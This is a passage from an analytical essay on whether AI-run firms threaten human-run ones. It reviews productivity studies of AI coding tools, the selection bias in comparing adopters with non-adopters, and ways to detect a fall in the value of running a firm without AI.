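That purpose also limits what we can learn from the trials. Andon Labs' founders never expected the boutique to make much money, and they had no matching human-run shop to compare it with. Many new human-run shops also lose money in their first months. Small shops have little revenue to cover the cost of the AI, and much of their work is physical. A firm that sold software or advice might suit AI agents better, though the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench had all lost money too. The public record may also be biased, since an owner whose AI-run firm was beating its rivals would have good reason not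 to tell them how.

### More code, slightly more software

There is far better evidence on firms whose people use AI. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for approval. The average active developer's monthly count rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

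The typical pull request also got larger, so the increase didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But it took ten months, and most of it came as developers gained experience with the tools, not when they first got them. The company also put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines finished products as well as code, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

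| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do at later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, take a single stage at which code and human effort initially matter equally, and hold human effort fixed. If the amount of code becomes *x* times what it was, output becomes

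(½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times what it was. Twice as much code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. More code than that adds almost nothing.

How dangerous a rival looks therefore depends heavily on where we measure output. Suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month and AI tools add $856, the average spending on one of the main tools at He and colleagues' company in April 2026. With the gains in the table, each commit costs 62% less than before, but each release costs only 19% less. In some trades, a 19% saving would still be enough to ruin a human-run rival. If the parts firm's rivals cut their prices by that much, a part would sell for 8.10, less than the 9 the human-run firm spends on it.

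More releases don't guarantee more customers either. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps found almost no users. So new apps as a group were taking no more users from established ones than before. The outlook is worse for anyone launching an app without AI, because they have to compete with many more newcomers for the same attention.

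An AI-run firm could escape the limit that human work imposes if its agents could do the later stages well enough. The company that He and colleagues studied moved partway toward this. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't increase, although this measure would miss slower damage. Much as Hendrycks described, a firm can thus drift toward being AI-run without anyone deciding that it should, as people run out of time to check the work.

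### When better firms adopt first

Comparing how often adopters and non-adopters fail could be a very misleading way to judge whether firms can still manage without AI. Suppose half of all firms are well run and have a 2% chance of failing each year, while the other half have a 6% chance. Four fifths of the well-run firms adopt AI, but only one fifth of the others do. Even if AI has no effect at all, 2.8% of adopters and 5.2% of non-adopters will fail each year. Someone who saw only those figures would conclude that doing without AI nearly doubles the risk of failure.

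Similarly, the developers in He and colleagues' study who adopted AI early were already far more productive, by nearly two standard deviations. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with the same person's output before adoption, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. This reduced the estimated gain from 2.09 times to 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about how much.

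Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters can't by itself show whether running a firm without AI has become less profitable, because adopters also affect the profits of the firms around them. Better statistics on adopters wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose that in one industry adopters' profit rises from 10 to 16 while non-adopters' profit stays at 10. In another, adopters' profit rises from 10 to 12 while non-adopters' profit falls from 10 to 6. The gap is 6 in both industries, but running a firm without AI has become less profitable only in the second. If price competition instead cut every firm's profit from 10 to 4, there would be no gap, even though human-run firms had lost most of their profit.

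We would therefore learn more by comparing whole markets. In towns or trades where AI-run competitors have arrived, a researcher could follow the firms that don't use AI and compare them with similar firms elsewhere. Even then, she would have to check that the AI-run firms hadn't picked markets where existing firms were already weak.

### How quickly the gap could close

The losses at the boutique and the café may not last, since AI agents are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing some kinds of code. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks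 researchers chose to delegate.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person does the task herself. At a success rate of 23%, delegating saves about 11 minutes per task on average. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes. At 95%, the person works an average of 39 minutes per task, 30 of them spent checking. The firm could then cut its costs further mainly by reducing the checks, which protect its owner.

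Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast the transformation happens. They criticise the view that sufficiently advanced AI will overcome these limits, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also say that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. Running a café is open-ended, and Mona's record fits this view.

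*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The value of the owner's fallback depends heavily on how soon AI-run rivals start to reduce its profit. In the earlier example, they cut the human-run parts firm's profit by 2 a year, which left it worth 24 instead of 100. If the same decline began ten years from now, the firm would be worth 71 today. With the AI-run firm worth 120 before agency loss, the bound on that loss would be 49 instead of 96. An owner who agreed with Kapoor and colleagues should therefore tolerate much less agency loss than one who expected AI-run rivals to take over soon, even if both expected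 their human-run firms to close eventually.

Slow organisational change protects human-run firms only if its causes also slow their rivals. A rule that requires a licensed person to give legal advice, or customers who don't trust an AI to do their accounts, would hold back a new AI-run firm as much as an existing firm. Habits, job descriptions and old software hold back only the firms that have them. In a study of one company by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% on newer code but by only about 12% on code from before 2022, an increase that could be due to chance. A new firm has no old code and nobody to retrain. In markets that are easy to enter, AI-run firms could therefore replace human-run ones while most existing firms were still reorganising. This weakens the argument that displacement will be slow, though new firms still have to find customers, and evidence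 from the app marketplaces suggests this is hard.

Kapoor and colleagues object to barriers such as bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, because they don't want to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake. But these barriers would also keep human-run law firms and taxi companies in business. Removing them would make services better or cheaper, but it would also make it harder for owners to fall back on running a firm without AI.

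### How to detect a fall in the fallback

If AI-run rivals were eroding the option of running a firm without AI in some market, the price of a given product should fall by more than the costs of the firms that make it without AI. Those firms' profits should then shrink, and more of them should close. Their total sales should fall as well as their market share. The sale prices of human-run firms should drop before their profits do, as the parts firm's value did.

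The trials and productivity studies above don't measure the profits or survival of firms that avoid AI. Demirer and colleagues follow programmers and apps, and He and colleagues follow developers inside one company. The nearest result, which Demirer and colleagues cite, is from a marketplace for stock images, where Goldberg and Lam (2026) found that supply grew greatly and established sellers lost ground. Demirer and colleagues also cite Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

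The stock-image result suggests that AI can take business from people who were already in a market. But images are a product AI makes directly, and many of the new sellers may have been people using AI tools. The result is therefore evidence that working without AI has become less valuable in one trade, but not that AI-run firms have beaten human-run ones. A firm can also lose customers without a rival taking them, if the customers start asking a chatbot to do the work instead.

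Firms that handed work to AI agents and later took it back would provide more direct evidence, since their results after the switch would show how well a firm can do after going back. But owners are more likely to go back if they expect to do well, so these results would overstate how well other firms would do. A long outage at a single AI supplier could avoid this problem, because its customers would suddenly have to work without its agents, whether or not they were ready, while rivals with other suppliers carried on. Researchers could estimate what it costs a firm to go back while its rivals keep using AI by recording how much business those customers lost each week. They would have to allow for the time it takes to hire and train people, which would make the first few weeks look worse than a planned return.
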